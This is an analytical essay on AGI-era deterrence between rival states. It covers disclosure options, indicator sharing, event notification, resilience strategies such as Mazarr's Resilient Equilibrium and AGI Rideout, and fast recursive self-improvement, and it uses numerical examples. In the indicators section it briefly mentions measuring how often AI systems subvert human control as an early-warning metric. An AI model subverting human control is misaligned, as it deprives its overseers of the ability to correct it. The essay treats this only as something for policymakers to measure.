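Two governments can change what they tell each other about their programs even if they never agree on a threshold. They can also try to make an attack less attractive, no matter how close the rival's program is to a danger point.

In the worked example, state A truthfully said that it was 24 months from AGI. State B thought its own danger point came 0 to 30 months before AGI as A defined it, estimated a 40 percent chance that it had to act at once, and attacked. The table lists four other things A could have told B.

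| Change in disclosure | What A might say | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Report against both thresholds | "We are 24 months from AGI as we define it, and 14 months from the automated researcher that worries you" | Inference from related proposals |
| Share indicators | "AI agents ran this many experiments last month, and people chose this many of them" | Published proposals |
| Give notice of events | "We will tell you when AI first trains its successor without supervision" | Published proposals, though the choice of event is an inference |
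| Use the earlier threshold | "Your threshold comes first, so we will measure our distance from that" | Inference |

### Reporting against both thresholds

B would first have to tell A what it fears. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that countries clarify whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated AI research. This suggests that A should then reply in B's terms.

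*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical deal of this kind. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, China threatens war, and the United States lets China check that American AI development is moving slowly. China's fear determines what the inspectors look for, and the monitoring applies mostly to the United States, which has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips in the scenario.

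If A says that it is 14 months from B's danger point, and B believes this, B can wait. A's estimate could be wrong by seven months without putting B in danger. But there is the 40 percent chance that an honest answer would make B certain it had to attack, so A might prefer not to reply, and B would draw its own conclusion from A's silence.

A's answer also tells B's planners how much time they have before the danger point, in the units they use. B takes a risk too. If it admits to fearing a cyberweapon that could disable its power grid, A learns where B feels weak. The method fails if B can't or won't name its danger point, or names a very early one to slow A down. It also fails if B cares about the gap between the two programs, which A can't measure alone.

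### Sharing indicators

A could instead give B the underlying figures and let B work out the distance. This suits a state that wants to keep its danger point secret. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments exchange the locations of major AI data centers and updates on their internal AI capabilities. Chan, Winter and colleagues want countries to develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers some candidates, including how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems subvert human control.

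If B concludes from the figures that the gap between the thresholds is 5 to 15 months, A is at least nine months from B's danger point, and B waits. If B concludes that the gap is 15 to 25 months, its estimate of the danger rises from 40 to 70 percent, and it attacks. B can't expect honest figures to lower its estimate on average, because the original 40 percent already accounts for both possibilities. The figures help because B would attack in every case without them, but with them it attacks only if they indicate the larger gap.

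A gives away little by listing large data centers that satellites can already see, but other figures are more sensitive. Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research, because this would help predict how quickly research could accelerate. They propose giving such data to governments and auditors, but an American company would be much less willing to let Beijing see it.

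Some of the most useful figures don't exist yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains. Two governments may also interpret the same figure differently, as Israel and the United States did with reports on Iran's uranium. And B may doubt that A has disclosed everything.

Much more intrusive access could reduce that last doubt. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China move their chips to licensed data centers and let each other's auditors inspect them. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, so State A, which expects AGI in two years, might reach it before the technology is ready.

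### Giving notice of agreed events

Under the Helsinki agreement, states gave notice of large maneuvers without having to agree on which ones were threatening. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes an early stage with a similar purpose. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials would exchange information over secure channels, so that neither country mistook rapid AI development for a sign of imminent aggression. Chan, Winter and colleagues also propose that countries share information about AI incidents.

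Suppose A promises to tell B when AI first trains a successor without supervision, and B is confident that this would happen nine months before B's danger point. As long as A stays silent and B trusts A, B knows that it has more than its six months of warning time, even if it doesn't know what A means by AGI.

B may suspect that A would hide the event. If B puts the chance of concealment at 20 percent, A's silence lowers B's estimate of the danger from 40 percent to about 13 percent, which is still above the 10 percent B will tolerate. B waits only if it thinks the chance of concealment is below one in seven.

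A would find the promise hardest to keep when it mattered most, because it would know that giving notice started a countdown. B would then have three months to negotiate before its last chance to act. The arrangement also fails if A's program can become dangerous without the event happening.

### Using the earlier threshold

When two states have different thresholds, they could measure distance from whichever comes first. None of the works discussed here proposes exactly this rule, but two arguments support it. Barnett thinks governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it, and should therefore act early. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier red lines if a recursion proves too fast.

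Mistakes in the other direction are also hard to undo. A state that had trained a dangerous model could not prove to its rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett notes that the files for the leading open models take up only about one terabyte, and that developers routinely save many copies during training. If A crossed B's threshold by accident and then stopped work, it might still be unable to show B that it had deleted the model.

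Suppose A is 24 months from its own threshold. If both states know that B's threshold comes 15 months before A's, A reports that it is nine months from B's threshold, and B waits. If B can say only that its threshold comes between 0 and 30 months before A's, the most cautious interpretation is that A crossed B's threshold six months ago. The rule would then make matters worse if B responded to a crossing with sabotage. It is safer to use the rule as a trigger for talks and inspections.

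A might have to accept scrutiny or limits up to 30 months sooner than it would under its own definition, and B would be tempted to choose an absurdly early threshold. Applying the earlier threshold to both programs would discourage this, though a state far behind would give up little. The rule also needs both thresholds to be stages in the same line of development. If one concerns robots and the other a cyberweapon, A would have to report on both.

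### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

All of these disclosures still leave B watching for the moment to attack. Mazarr wants to give states less reason to do so. He expects AGI to arrive gradually and unevenly, partly because he thinks greater intelligence won't bring proportional gains in fields as complex as biology or strategic decision-making. Even when AI makes discoveries, scientists have to validate them and factories have to turn them into products, which can take years. He also expects developers to need new approaches to training, which would make progress less uniform.

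In Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the two countries' pledges not to preempt each other's AI progress are only a starting point. The United States would support its own pledge by using new AI capabilities with restraint, improving its intelligence on foreign programs, and continuing to invest in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr puts the most emphasis on resilience, including stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, and practice at working with damaged systems. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike, and that MAIM inverts this logic by relying on first strikes.

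Resilience could affect B's calculation more than a pledge alone, which A could make whatever it intended. Suppose A's precautions halve the chance that sabotage works, and B's own defenses halve its possible loss to 50 units. Attacking would then save B an average of 10 units, the same amount it would lose by attacking. With slightly better defenses on either side, B would wait, even though it still saw a 40 percent chance that A was within its warning time.

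Gradual arrival helps in a different way. If B's loss of 100 units came in ten equal steps, a 40 percent chance of losing 10 units at the next step would not justify an attack that would itself lose B 10 units. But B could let every step pass for the same reason and eventually lose all 100, unless it caught up or adapted between steps. Mazarr's strategy therefore depends on both countries staying roughly level. He writes about how the United States can avoid falling behind, while American chip controls make it harder for China to do the same.

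### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy depends less on AGI arriving gradually. It is meant to get the United States through the transition without a strategic disaster, whatever course the technology takes. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War, when planners spoke of "riding out" a nuclear attack with enough forces left to respond.

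Resilience does more to deter a rival from attacking than to reassure it. If state A protects its data centers, sabotage by state B is less likely to work, but B would lose just as much if A crossed the danger point. B has less to fear only if it can counter what A might build. An American Rideout strategy would therefore reassure China mainly if China adopted something similar.

For nuclear powers, protecting the ability to retaliate may be a more useful precaution than anything done at AI laboratories. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon relays a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy antisubmarine forces. A government that trusted its ability to retaliate could worry less about how close its rival was to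 AGI, though Fearon warns that new nuclear deployments can create their own dangers.

Mueller's chapter in the same volume also considers rewards. If B received a benefit from A worth more than 30 units and would forfeit it by attacking, B would lose more through sabotage than the 40 units it saves on average. If the United States were making concessions to China, the benefit might be access to the previous generation of American models. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. He also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. Such restraint would reassure a rival under almost any definition of AGI, but AI companies have strong incentives to oversell, and the American government has relatively little say in the matter.

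### What if a recursion is fast?

Defenses that take years to build could come too late if AI starts improving itself quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how quickly this might happen using r, the returns to research effort, which measures growth in AI research labor against the rising difficulty of finding new improvements. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if r is above 1.

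They cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If B then needed two years to protect its power grid, A could make what would be 20 years of progress at today's pace in that time.

The estimates rely on limited data, and other things may well hold research back. Laboratories could run short of computing power for experiments, and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan, Winter and colleagues also think AI might become superhuman in fields such as cyberattack and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general, and that new technologies would still require experiments and supply chains. Software could therefore improve very fast while military power changed more slowly, as Mazarr expects.

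Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change the situation. In that case, his pledges would be the weakest part of the strategy, because a leader who expected to lose everything within months would have little reason to keep one. Defenses already in place would still help. The possibility of a fast recursion is therefore a good reason to doubt the pledges, but also a reason to build the defenses sooner.

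### When hardening looks like a bid for dominance

A state that protects its AI program may also provoke the attack it wants to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to cause panic. The rival might have to act sooner, as Israel feared it would if Iran's nuclear program entered a "zone of immunity". Suppose state A's new defenses would double rival B's warning time to 12 months, raising the chance that B has to act now from 40 to 60 percent. B would still give up on sabotage if the finished defenses cut its chance of success below one in six, but it has a strong incentive to attack before A finishes them.

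Mueller accepts that a state can't maximize both the protection that deters a rival and the vulnerability that reassures one. But he points out that most ways of protecting an AI industry provide little offensive military power, and he considers better tools for tracing attacks clearly desirable. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience as part of a competitive national AI strategy. That argument may persuade governments to pay for resilience, but it could also encourage a rival to see resilience as part of a plan to win.

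Some protections are easier to combine with openness than others. Mazarr's suggestion of hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry would conflict with Barnett's proposal to share data center locations and with Mazarr's own call for transparency. Spare equipment and the ability to rebuild don't require secrecy. A could tell B where its data centers were, admit inspectors, and still expect to recover from sabotage. This would be hard to mistake for the secretive hardening that alarms Hendrycks and Khoja. But B would be inspecting a program it could no longer stop, and inspections would not reduce what B stood to lose if A crossed the danger point.
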